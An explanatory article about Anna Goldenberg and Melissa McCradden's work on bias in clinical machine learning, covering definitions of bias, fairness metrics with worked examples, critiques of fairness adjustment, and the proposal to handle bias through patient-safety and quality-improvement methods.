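# Anna Goldenberg and Melissa McCradden on bias in health care machine learning

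## The authors and what they mean by bias

Anna Goldenberg, a computer scientist, and Melissa McCradden, a bioethicist, worked together at the Hospital for Sick Children (SickKids) in Toronto on what hospitals and regulators should do when a clinical prediction model works worse, or does more harm, for some groups of patients than for others. Such models use a patient's records to estimate the chance of an event such as cardiac arrest. In 2020 they and four colleagues proposed that hospitals handle bias in these models as they handle other avoidable harm, with the methods of patient safety and quality improvement. The proposal depends on a particular meaning of "bias", a word that people in this field use in several ways.

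### The collaboration

Goldenberg trained in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. SickKids' staff page *Anna Goldenberg* lists her as a senior scientist in genetics and genome biology at the hospital, an associate professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, and associate research director for health at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Her lab's work includes early warning systems. She and the physician Mjaye Mazwi, who also wrote about bias with McCradden, led a grant from 2019 to 2022 for a tool to predict cardiac arrest in children.

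McCradden has a doctorate in neuroscience and a master's degree in bioethics. She was the first to hold a fellowship in the ethics of AI in health care that SickKids and the Vector Institute jointly supported. Goldenberg and Randi Zlotnik Shaul, of the hospital's bioethics department, supervised her, according to IFPOC's profile *Melissa McCradden*. She worked at SickKids as a bioethicist from 2019 and became its director of AI in medicine in 2022. In 2024 she moved to Australia. The University of Adelaide's staff page *APrf Melissa McCradden* lists her as a deputy director of the Australian Institute for Machine Learning and AI director of a women's and children's hospital network. She is still an adjunct scientist at SickKids and still publishes with Goldenberg. McCradden is the first author and Goldenberg the last of a 2025 study of what makes a "good" decision with AI in pediatric care.

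McCradden is first author of all four papers that matter most here, and Goldenberg co-wrote all but the first. McCradden wrote that paper, a 2020 critique of algorithmic fairness, with Shalmali Joshi, Mazwi and James Anderson. The same four wrote an article that year with Goldenberg and Zlotnik Shaul in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* (JAMIA), which contains the patient safety proposal. McCradden wrote the 2022 research ethics framework for testing clinical models with Goldenberg, Zlotnik Shaul, Anderson and three others. The fourth paper is JustEFAB, the hospital's 2023 guideline for handling bias across a model's life.

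Goldenberg had come to the subject before any of these. In August 2019 *Nature Medicine* published "Do no harm", a roadmap for responsible machine learning in health care by thirteen researchers, with Jenna Wiens as first author and Goldenberg as senior author. McCradden was not among them. Goldenberg complained in a University of Toronto news report, *Framework Stresses Responsible Machine Learning* (Giroday, 2019), that most models "are currently being developed in silos", far from the clinical problems and settings they will affect. The roadmap proposed putting clinicians, hospital administrators, regulators, nurses, patients and families on the team alongside the machine learning researchers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author, gave a further reason for this in the same report: definitions of conditions change over time, as do treatments and populations, so nobody can pull a dataset once,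 train a model on it and consider the work finished.

The roadmap also uses the phrase "pernicious bias", a year before the JAMIA article defined it. The passage says social inequality is likely to influence the data used to train models, and it mentions bias toward the people who contribute the most data.

### How inequality gets into a model

A clinical prediction model learns from past patients whose outcomes are already known. For each patient, the developers collect features (age, diagnoses, test results, prescriptions) from one period and a label, the outcome they want to predict, from a later one. A learning procedure then adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible across the whole set of patients. For a new patient, the model computes a score from the features, and staff choose the threshold above which a patient is flagged.

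This procedure does not separate a patient's body from the patient's dealings with the health system. In *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care*, Chen, Pierson and colleagues (2021) cite a large study of laboratory tests in which facts about the process of care predicted three-year survival better than the patient's physiology did. If the process of care is unequal, the model also learns that inequality.

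Some of the inequality is in who appears in the data. Chen and colleagues report that in the United States, uninsured Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than privately insured white patients to have a primary care provider with an electronic record system, so datasets built from such systems tend to miss them. A dataset can also include too few members of a group for a model to learn from. One model for predicting acute kidney injury was trained on data from 703,782 adults, of whom 6.38% were women, and performed worse for women.

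What staff record also matters. Clinical records often leave out menstrual cycles, although these affect many aspects of health. Canada and France do not record race and ethnicity in their national health databases, so researchers who rely on those databases cannot measure a model's accuracy and error rates for each racial group. Large differences between groups could therefore go unnoticed.

Bias can also come from the choice of label, and the best-documented case is American. In 2019, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial risk score. By industry estimates, health systems apply scores of this type to about 200 million people a year. They used this one to choose patients for a program that gives people with complex needs extra nursing time and appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile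 qualified automatically. For those above the 55th, a primary care doctor received the patient's details and considered enrollment. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, along with the patients' later health, which outsiders rarely get. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 for White patients, and across the range of scores their hypertension and diabetes were more severe. Yet the algorithm did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year, and its predictions were about right for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs came to $35,541 per Black patient and $34,059 per White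 patient.

Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues look to other explanations in the literature: practical barriers (transport, work and child care), discrimination, and mistrust of the health system. Whatever the reasons, an accurate forecast of spending made Black patients look healthier than they were.

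To estimate how many people this kept out of the program, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the number of chronic conditions as a rough measure of need. In a second experiment, closer to what a developer could do, the team trained new models on the same data with different labels. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The model trained on illness was moderately worse at identifying high-cost patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost.

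Doctors' judgment made little difference. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been enrolled at random at the same rates within each band of scores. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and found the same pattern. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

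### Measuring a gap

By one common measure, the original algorithm was not biased. A hypothetical model, tested on 1,000 patients in each of two groups, can illustrate the different measures.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 120 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 90 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
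| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags. Equalized odds is a fairness definition that requires both to be equal across groups. In symbols, if *Y* is the true outcome, *Ŷ* the model's flag and *G* the group, then P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *G*) must be the same for every group, both when *y* = 1 and when *y* = 0. The invented model does not meet this definition, because it misses 40% of the ill patients in group B and only 20% of those in group A. Developers often aim for equalized odds. *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, for example, trains clinical models explicitly to meet it.

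A model's scores are calibrated across groups if patients with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. For a score *R*, an outcome *Y*, and groups A and B, this means E[*Y* | *R*, A] = E[*Y* | *R*, B]. If the score is meant as a probability, about 20 in every 100 patients with a score of 20% should have the condition in each group.

These are all group measures. *What is Fair?* (2024), a review of the field, also describes measures that compare similar individuals and measures that rest on causal models. Obermeyer and colleagues note that no model can be expected to satisfy every definition at once, so a developer has to choose. They chose calibration as the measure closest to the program's purpose, but the result still depended on what *Y* stood for. The algorithm was calibrated across race when *Y* was cost, but badly miscalibrated when *Y* was health.

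The dependence on the recorded outcome extends beyond health care. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus give an example from lending in a 2020 essay, which Stoyanovich and Wood reprint for their students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. A lender approves the same percentage of people who repay, with and without a disability, so the two groups have equal sensitivity in the terms used above. But discrimination by employers may have made it harder for disabled people to repay, and the measure does not capture that.

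### Three things that "bias" can mean

A statistical gap is a difference between groups in one of these numbers. It describes the model's output but doesn't by itself show whether the difference is unfair.

In 2020, McCradden, Goldenberg and their colleagues defined "pernicious bias" as differences in health conditions, recorded in health data, that are related to social inequality. This bias exists before anyone builds a model. For example, poor housing makes some children ill more often, and their records correctly reflect this.

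Ethically significant bias is a performance gap that would lead to systematically different treatment based on identity rather than clinical need. Finding it requires knowing what staff will do with the output, which no test on stored data can reveal. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, instead base their discussion of clinical prediction on a distinction between algorithmic bias and algorithmic fairness.

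The cost algorithm had all three: a gap in illness at equal scores, an unequal history of care behind that gap, and a program that admitted people by score. But the three need not occur together. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, trained four kinds of model to recognize new obesity in 9,554 children from the Philadelphia area, half newly obese and half matched controls. The models' average probability of ranking a randomly chosen child with obesity above one without ranged from 0.72 to 0.80. The models did somewhat better for Black children and for children on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes.

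Campbell and colleagues suspect that this is because the diagnoses most closely tied to obesity were more common in those children's records. If they are right, the better performance reflects the children's worse health. The statistical gap probably has pernicious bias behind it, but no treatment depends on these models, so it is too early to say whether the gap is ethically significant.

Color blindness is a cleaner test because the large difference between men and women does not come from social inequality. The common red-green forms come from genes on the X chromosome, of which men usually have one copy and women two. Among people of northern European descent, roughly 8% of men and 0.5% of women are affected. In a group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, an accurate model would flag about 80 men and 5 women without wronging anyone, yet it would fail some definitions of fairness. Demographic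 parity, which Kusner and Loftus describe as giving the same predictions on average to different groups, would require equal numbers of flags. If the model flagged 40 people of each sex, it would miss at least 40 color-blind men and wrongly flag at least 35 women.

Suppose instead that the developers trained the model almost entirely on men, and it finds 90% of color-blind men but only 40% of color-blind women. It misses eight men and three women, so a simple count of missed patients would make men look worse off, but women are worse off because the model is less sensitive for them. If a school relies on the model to decide which children get help with color-coded material, an affected girl is much more likely than an affected boy to go without it, although she needs it just as much. This makes the gap in sensitivity ethically significant, though the sixteenfold difference in how common the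 condition is still isn't an ethical problem.

This is easy to sort out in genetics but harder in most of medicine. Starke, De Clercq and Elger (2021), in *Towards a pragmatist dealing with algorithmic bias in medical machine learning*, object that when people curate training data, telling a true difference between groups from an unjust bias "can be next to impossible". The cost algorithm partly supports their objection. The researchers could not tell from spending records alone whether lower spending on Black patients meant less illness or less care, so they needed diagnoses and laboratory results. Diagnoses have a milder form of the same weakness, because patients who seldom see a doctor receive fewer of them. If Black patients in that hospital also went undiagnosed more often, the true difference in illness at the 97th percentile was larger than 26.3%.

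## Why adjusting the model does not make care fair

When a model misses more of the sick patients in one group than in another, algorithmic fairness methods alter its training data, learning procedure or outputs until it meets a mathematical definition of fairness, such as equalized odds. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues (2020) argued in *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer* that such methods are unlikely to solve health care's bias problem. Their critique appeared as a one-page conference abstract and, later that year, as a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Goldenberg was not an author of either version, though the JAMIA article cites the critique.

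### The four premises

The first premise is that fairness methods rely on an assumption that they cannot establish, namely that the effect of bias on a health outcome can be quantified for people of a given identity. Taken literally, this overstates what a method needs. A developer can equalize sensitivity across groups using only each patient's group, recorded outcome and model flag, without estimating how much prejudice contributed to anyone's illness. The assumption is needed when someone calls the adjusted model free of bias, which would follow only if the gap the developer closed were the same size as the effect of bias.

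Nobody knows that size because, according to the second premise, social and structural factors combine "in complex and unknown ways" to make health unequal. Some of the resulting differences are biological, and a model should use them because they help to predict the event. Others come from prejudice or poor access to care, and sometimes both kinds occur together. For each task, a developer would have to decide which factors are fair to use. Starke and colleagues raised the same difficulty about choosing training data.

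Third, a corrected prediction may no longer match the patient's real risk. Suppose children in one district have a 30% chance of a hospital stay within a year because of damp housing, and children in a drier district have a 10% chance. Demographic parity would require the same average prediction for both groups, say 20%. The model would then underestimate the risk for children in the damp district, who might lose follow-up care, and their housing would still be damp.

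Equalized odds allows different averages, but enforcing it has drawbacks too. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained models to minimize *L* + λ*R*, where *L* is the prediction error, *R* measures the difference between groups, and λ sets the weight given to *R*. They tested 25 combinations of database, clinical outcome and patient attribute. In almost all of them, the penalties worsened several measures of performance within groups, rather than just moving accuracy from one group to another. However, they scored the models against recorded outcomes. If those records are faulty, a model that matches them less closely isn't necessarily worse for patients.

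The last premise is that once a model has passed, developers and clinicians may take it to be objective and assume that fair predictions mean fair outcomes. Any harm would become visible only in the long term, not at the bedside when staff have to decide.

McCradden and colleagues still call fairness methods "valuable approaches to highlight inequalities in health". A hospital can accept their whole argument and keep measuring sensitivity in every group.

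### Fair on the records, unfair to patients

An invented example shows how a model can pass a fairness test and still fail one group. Two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 who are sick. Doctors have diagnosed all 200 in group A but only 100 in group B. The model flags 80% of the diagnosed patients and 10% of everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 200 | 200 |
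| Recorded cases | 200 | 100 |
| Recorded cases flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Everyone else flagged | 80 of 800 | 90 of 900 |
| Sensitivity on the records | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate on the records | 10% | 10% |
| Sick patients flagged, recorded or not | 160 | 90 |
| True sensitivity | 80% | 45% |

Equalized odds holds exactly on the records. But the 900 "others" in group B include 100 sick people without a diagnosis, and the model flags only 10 of them. It therefore finds 90 of the 200 sick patients in group B and misses 110, while it misses only 40 in group A. A developer with only the records could not detect this difference.

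A good model can also fail the test. Suppose a second model recognizes illness equally well in both groups, whether or not the patients have been diagnosed. In group B, it flags 160 of the 200 sick patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones. But 80 of the sick patients it flags are undiagnosed, so the records make those correct flags look like false alarms. The false positive rate in group B then appears to be 160 out of 900, or about 18%, against 10% in group A. One way to make this model pass would be to flag fewer people in group B, including fewer sick people whom no doctor has diagnosed.

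Which of these models a developer gets depends partly on how easily the learning procedure can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment on medical images in which the researchers relabeled 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy. For each combination of dataset and patient attribute, they trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested them all on correct labels. The easier the groups were to tell apart, the more accuracy the models lost on the mislabeled group. When the images revealed little about group membership, that group was mostly unharmed, because the models learned from the other group what the disease looks like.

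### Race as a model input

Giving a model each patient's race makes the groups very easy to distinguish. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of doing this. They trained two neural networks on 376,211 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department. The networks were identical except that one received race as an input. They repeated the training 50 times to average out chance variation.

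The model's overall accuracy was 76.8% with or without race as an input. But adding race lowered the average predicted chance of admission by 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5.0 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 points for White patients. Sensitivity, the share of admitted patients whom the model flagged, fell from 53.5% to 43.2% for Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% for Hispanic patients. In the validation data, that amounts to roughly 735 more missed admissions among Black patients and 234 more among Hispanic patients. The model with race also raised fewer false alarms in both groups, so the additional missed admissions did not lower overall accuracy.

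Leaving race out narrowed the gap in sensitivity between White and Black patients from 22 points to 11, but did not close it.

These figures have the same weakness as the records in the invented example, because an admission is a decision. The hospital admitted 43.4% of White patients, 28.6% of Black patients and 25.0% of Hispanic patients. The data lack much of the social information that could explain the difference, and they don't show whether the doctor or the patient made the choice. If doctors sent home some Black patients who needed admission, the evaluation counts the model as correct for not flagging them. Licoppe and colleagues suggest that race may be more useful for auditing a model than for making its predictions, though they note that the debate is still open.

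### The case for adjusting models

Rajkomar and colleagues set out the opposing view before the critique appeared, in *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (2018). They argued that a system built to maximize efficiency may do so at the expense of disadvantaged patients, and that health equity will not come about unless people design for it. They wanted developers to build distributive justice, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, into models from the start. Depending on the case, this could mean aiming for equal patient outcomes, equal model performance or equal allocation of resources. They also recommended a participatory process. Their position is more careful than the one McCradden and colleagues attack, because it treats patients' outcomes as a goal separate from the model's error rates.

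Paulus and Kent argue that replacing an algorithm with a person's judgment does not remove the unfairness and only makes it harder to see, whereas anyone can inspect a formal prediction. This is a good reply to someone who would give up clinical models because of the fourth premise, but McCradden and colleagues don't propose giving them up.

Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, go further and defend "affirmative" algorithms, which are designed to perform better for disadvantaged groups. They agree with the critics that fairness should not be judged by a model's outputs. In their view, the final decision, which clinician and algorithm reach together, has to be fair. But they conclude from this that a model may perform unequally if it leads to fair decisions, so their argument allows more intervention in the model.

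Some technical methods did narrow the gaps they targeted. In 2023, *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* tested reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, as a way to screen emergency patients for COVID-19. The Oxford team gave a larger reward for a correct answer when the patient came from an ethnic group with few members in the data. They trained the model on patients from Oxford's hospitals and tested it on 38,964 patients from three other hospital trusts. The table compares the model with an ordinary neural network. "Spread" is the standard deviation of sensitivity across ethnic groups, and specificity is the share of uninfected patients the model does not flag.

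| Test site | Spread, ordinary network | Spread, reinforcement learning | Specificity, ordinary network | Specificity, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 0.066 | 0.047 | 63.1% | 51.2% |
| Birmingham | 0.069 | 0.057 | 66.7% | 57.4% |
| Bedfordshire | 0.059 | 0.030 | 80.3% | 69.1% |

Sensitivity became more equal at all three sites, but false positive rates became less equal at Portsmouth. For every 100 uninfected patients, the new model wrongly flagged 9 to 12 more. At Bedfordshire it also found more of the infected patients (93.5% against 87.0%), so some of the extra false positives there came in exchange for higher sensitivity.

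The team reports that the model did not fully meet equalized odds. It also concedes that ethnicity is linked to factors such as place of residence and socioeconomic status, which makes its precise contribution to a COVID-19 diagnosis hard to define. This concession, from people who build these methods, is close to the second premise. The training data for this task did not include patients whose ethnicity the hospital had recorded as "unknown", "mixed" or "other".

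### Which premises survive

In *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) challenge the first premise most directly by quantifying the bias from unequal testing. They agree that nobody can solve the problem in the invented example from predictors and recorded outcomes alone, so they add each patient's history of tests. In a disease that steadily worsens, people whom doctors seldom test tend to be diagnosed late, at an advanced stage. Test results and stages at diagnosis therefore carry information about the cases that doctors have not yet found. The method treats the true stage of disease as hidden and estimates it from the tests. It then estimates who would probably have been diagnosed if doctors had tested everyone as often as the best-monitored group, and developers train the prediction model on those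 outcomes.

In simulated data, where the researchers knew the truth, an ordinary model predicted too little disease in the underdiagnosed group, with 1.34 diagnoses for every one it predicted. The correction brought the ratio close to 1. When the simulated test missed some cases, the corrected ratio was 1.20, closer to 1 than the ordinary model's 1.33.

The team then applied the method to kidney disease in 123,460 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test in any six months, and women had lower odds than men. For people without diabetes, the correction moved the ratio from 1.55 to 1.01. This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers scored the model against outcomes that their method had filled in, and nobody screened the participants to find the missing cases. Still, a model without ethnicity, sex or deprivation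 as inputs also had a ratio of 1.55, so removing those inputs did not correct for the unequal testing.

So the first premise is too strong as a general claim. Researchers can quantify one route by which bias enters the records if they have extra data and accept some assumptions (here, that the disease never improves and the tests are never wrong). They have not quantified the whole effect of bias on anyone's health, which they would need to do before claiming to have removed it.

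The second premise largely holds. In the same kidney data, non-White patients and those in the most deprived areas had more tests than others, the reverse of what one might expect. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suspect that these patients had other illnesses missing from the data. They add that a developer who finds the pattern misleading could leave ethnicity and deprivation out of the correction. That choice depends on what the developer believes caused the pattern, which the records don't establish.

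Clinical knowledge can sometimes explain why a model performs worse for one group. In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) built their framework around a model that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. The model's label relied partly on low blood pressure, which suited neurological patients badly because they receive drugs that keep their pressure high. The team could identify that cause by asking how doctors treat these patients. When a gap comes from biology or the clinical situation, Hoche and colleagues advise developers to document it and restrict the model's use if necessary, rather than try to equalize performance. But their data did not include ethnicity or socioeconomic status, so they could not examine the harder cases involving those factors.

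The third premise holds only where the recorded outcome is right. There, forcing predictions to be equal moves them away from real risk, as in the damp housing example. But if doctors have missed half the cases in a group, the uncorrected prediction is already wrong, and a correction can bring it closer to the truth. McCradden and colleagues write that performance would suffer because developers judge a model by how well it tracks "true events". In practice developers mostly have recorded events, and the critique is less convincing where the two differ. Correcting the label, as the researchers did when they retrained the American cost algorithm to predict illness, is therefore easier to defend than equalizing the outputs.

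Finding a faulty label without knowing the right one is difficult, though. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) look for places where a model's confident prediction differs from the outline a person drew around an object in an image, and compare how often this happens in each group. Their method for reducing the bias works if the developer correctly picks a group with cleaner labels as the reference. They warn that even then, the differences may be the model's mistakes.

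The statistical part of the fourth premise now has good support. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025), by researchers at Google, SickKids and three universities, shows that when data reflect real-world disparities, equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness, even if the data represent the population well. When the data leave some people out selectively, comparisons between groups may be invalid unless the analyst states how those people came to be left out. The researchers want developers to keep reporting subgroup performance, together with their assumptions about causes. None of these studies tested the other part of the premise, which predicts that people stop looking once a model has passed a fairness test.

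Hofmann (2025), in *Biases in AI*, concludes that hospitals must for now accept some remaining bias and disclose it, including when they ask patients for informed consent. In a review he cites of models built on health records, 80% of the studies that tried to reduce bias reported better performance afterward, 13.3% found no change, and the rest had results that depended on the measure. He also warns against "bias numbness", the attitude that nobody needs to care about bias because it is inevitable. But a hospital can disclose only the bias it knows about, and one with only the records of group B would report a sensitivity of 80%.

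## Treating bias as a matter of patient safety

A hospital that has to accept some bias in its models still needs to know how much harm the bias does. To find out, McCradden, Goldenberg and their colleagues draw on two existing hospital practices in the JAMIA article. Patient safety means finding, reporting and preventing avoidable harm in care. Quality improvement means repeatedly measuring care and changing it.

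### From unequal data to a duty to measure

The argument has five steps:

1. Bias that reflects social inequality affects how well machine learning models perform in health care, and the evidence for this is growing.
2. Developers intend these models to inform decisions about patients.
3. A model that performs worse for some patients could therefore make existing inequalities worse.
4. So someone has to measure the effects of bias on models and reduce the danger.
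5. Patient safety and quality improvement suit this task, because they aim to minimize harm while promoting accountability, justice and transparency.

The American cost algorithm shows that the first three steps hold, at least for one model. The fifth step is the article's own contribution, and it changes what people look at. The invented model finds 80% of ill patients in group A and 60% in group B. An algorithmic fairness method is designed to shrink that 20-point difference, while a safety team would ask what happened to the patients the model missed. They may have come to no harm if nurses check everyone hourly anyway, but some may have died if nurses have begun to skip checks on patients without a flag.

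The JAMIA article recommends measuring how bias affects models, which doesn't conflict with the first premise of the critique of fairness methods, because that premise concerns how bias affects people's health. A hospital can count how often a model fails to flag asthma attacks in children from a particular neighborhood, even though nobody can work out from one child's record how much of her asthma comes from discrimination in housing.

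A safety team has an advantage over a developer when the recorded outcomes are faulty, because the team can read the charts and ask the nurse who was on duty.

The authors want better decisions in light of "controllable and uncontrollable factors". In the damp housing example, the hospital cannot repair the housing that makes children ill, but it can control the threshold at which a model flags a child and the care that follows. The distinction matters for accountability because it would be odd to hold a ward responsible for the housing market. However, a factor that seems uncontrollable may turn out to be controllable. The cost algorithm's label might have looked like a fixed limitation of the available data until researchers trained models on chronic illness instead.

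Justice is the hardest of the four principles to derive from ordinary safety work. Suppose a new alarm setting prevents 30 injuries a year in group A and 5 in group B, where injuries were already more common. The change is a success by the usual standard because it prevents 35 injuries in total, but it widens the gap between the groups. A team that takes justice seriously has to count injuries separately for each group. It then has to decide whether to keep a change that helps both groups, but unequally, and it can't decide that just by minimizing harm.

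### What a safety team would have to look for

Challen, Denny and colleagues had already treated AI bias as a safety problem in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019), which they wrote partly for hospital safety staff who have to judge medical AI. By bias they mostly mean a mismatch between the data a system was trained on and the patients it is later used on. In one example, kidney injury became less common over the years, and a model that predicted it raised more and more false alarms. In another, a system for reading eye scans worked on images from one machine but not on those from another.

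They mention social inequality only briefly, when they imagine systems that triage patients or screen referrals on their own, and call it a complex discussion "beyond the remit of this article". The JAMIA article focuses on that subject. Still, several hazards on the earlier list are directly relevant to unequal care.

One risk is automation complacency. Challen and colleagues explain that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it is usually reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is nearly over. Staff come to trust a model that works well for most patients, and they may also trust it for the patients for whom it works badly.

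In an experiment that The Pathologist described in April 2026, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, with and without AI assistance. The AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of the cases they had first judged correctly, wrong advice led them to abandon the right answer. If doctors defer at the same rate whoever the patient is, a model that gives wrong advice twice as often for one group will lead them to abandon correct judgments about twice as often in that group.

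An average can also hide errors in the patients whom a mistake would harm most. In an example on The Health Care Blog, a human reader and an AI system each find 95% of cancers, most of which are not very dangerous. If 5 in every 100 are aggressive, the AI system could miss all five and still score 95%, while the human misses only harmless ones. A breakdown by race or sex would not necessarily reveal this, so a safety team also has to group patients by how much a mistake would harm them.

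Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to catch. Challen and colleagues describe a system that predicts a poor prognosis for certain cancer patients, who then receive palliative instead of curative treatment. Suppose curative treatment would save 40 of 100 patients from a poor district. A model trained on earlier patients there, many of whom reached a doctor late, predicts that all 100 will die. If doctors act on the prediction, all 100 die and the model's measured accuracy is 100%, even though it would have been wrong about 40 of them had they all received curative treatment.

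This is a problem for the JAMIA proposal if the article's phrase "relevant performance metrics" means only accuracy and error rates, because those would improve as the harm grew. The hospital would also have to record which treatments each group received and compare patients' outcomes with those from before it adopted the model.

### Whose harm gets reported

A more general objection is that hospital safety systems rely heavily on voluntary staff reports of avoidable harm, and staff may not report harm to all patients equally.

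Schulson, Novack and colleagues (2020), in *Inpatient patient safety events in vulnerable populations*, tested this at a large academic hospital in the United States. They examined 141,877 adult hospital stays between October 2014 and December 2018, counting safety events through voluntary reports and an automated search. Employees used an online system to report harm and near misses, from falls and missed doses to failures of respect. Software searched the electronic records for nine warning signs, such as a bloodstream infection or very low blood sugar in a patient on insulin. When a research nurse checked the automated method against the records of 237 intensive care admissions, it had caught all the harms she found, and 93% of its alerts were correct.

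Staff reported at least one event in 10.6% of stays, and the software found at least one in 4.6%. The researchers compared groups of patients, adjusting for age, sex, diagnosis, severity of illness, length of stay and other factors. In the table, a ratio below 1 means fewer recorded events than in the comparison group. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Patients | Voluntary reports | Automated detection |
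|---|---|---|
| Black | No significant difference | 1.11 (1.03–1.20) |
| Latino | 0.90 (0.83–0.98) | 1.06 (0.93–1.20) |
| Asian | 0.87 (0.80–0.96) | No significant difference |
| Limited English | 0.89 (0.85–0.94) | No significant difference |
| On Medicaid or uninsured | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The software found 11% more events among Black patients, but the staff's reports did not show this difference, and it disappeared when the researchers added the two counts together. Staff reported about a tenth fewer events for Latino patients, Asian patients and people with limited English, although the software found no significantly lower rate in any of these groups.

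The two systems mostly record different things, so both could be right. Black patients might suffer more infections and medication errors, while Asian patients might have fewer falls. Schulson and colleagues think under-reporting is more likely. Staff would probably learn of a communication failure through the voluntary system, and patients who speak little English are likely to have more of these failures, yet the reports showed fewer events for them. The researchers suggest that staff may notice harm more easily when the patient is White and speaks English, and that such patients may find it easier to speak up.

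That inference is reasonable, but the study does not prove it. A more direct test would compare, across groups, the share of software-detected events that staff had also reported. The results also come from a single hospital, where 11.4% of stays had no recorded race or ethnicity.

A hospital that relied on staff reports to find a biased model could miss the bias if staff reported a smaller share of the model's errors in one group than in another. Suppose the model misses 20 of every 100 ill patients in group A and 40 of every 100 in group B. If staff report half of the misses in group A and a quarter of those in group B, the safety office receives ten reports about each group and concludes that the model treats them alike.

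Even if every incident were reported, the reports alone wouldn't reveal the bias. Each report describes one event, and a missed patient in group B looks just like a missed patient in group A. Finding the bias requires dividing the misses by the number of ill patients in each group, and incident reports don't contain that number.

### How far active measurement helps

The JAMIA article calls for quantified performance, which requires more than a reporting system. If a hospital runs the model on every patient and compares its flags with what later happened, nobody has to notice an error or decide that it deserves a report. This answers the objection about unequal reporting fairly well, but it does not solve the problem of unequal records.

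One of the nine automated warning signs is low blood sugar, which software can detect only if someone has measured it. If nurses test one group less often, the automated count for that group will be too low as well, for the same reason that undiagnosed patients are left out of a model's measured sensitivity. Some harms never enter a laboratory system. None of the nine signs covers discrimination or emotional harm, though the voluntary system had categories for both. A hospital would do best to keep both counts and investigate where they disagree, since the disagreement was the most informative finding in this study.

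Small numbers are another obstacle. If a hospital sees ten patients a year from one group who have the condition and the model detects six, the estimated sensitivity is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88%. The hospital couldn't tell whether the model works worse for this group or the result was due to chance. It would have to wait several years or pool its results with other hospitals, and pooling requires somebody with authority over more than one hospital.

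*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) examined four common models that predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. All four had been available for more than a decade and were widely used, but had undergone little or no evaluation for bias. The checklist found several ways they could perform unequally. Difficulty is a poor excuse for not evaluating them sooner, because they are simple statistical models and much easier to examine than a neural network.

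Quality improvement also requires changing care in response to measurements. *Mitigated deployment strategy for ethical AI in clinical settings* compares two responses to a model that serves some group badly. Under selective deployment, the hospital does not use the model for that group, which protects those patients from its errors but also denies them any benefit. Under mitigated deployment, the hospital uses the model for everyone and adds safeguards to that group's care, such as having a clinician check again when the model raises no flag. The second approach fits the patient safety tradition better because it changes the work around the tool. But it depends on people overruling the model when it is wrong, and the pathology experiment found that experts sometimes fail to do so.

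### The response, and what regulators ask for

The JAMIA article seems to have drawn no sustained rebuttal, and there is no sign that a regulator based its rules on it. Goldenberg later co-wrote *Regulating the Safety of Health-Related Artificial Intelligence* (Da Silva, Flood and colleagues, 2022), which cites the *Lancet Digital Health* critique but not her earlier JAMIA article. The 2022 paper does share that article's main idea, since it calls for Canada's regulator to treat algorithmic bias as part of safety.

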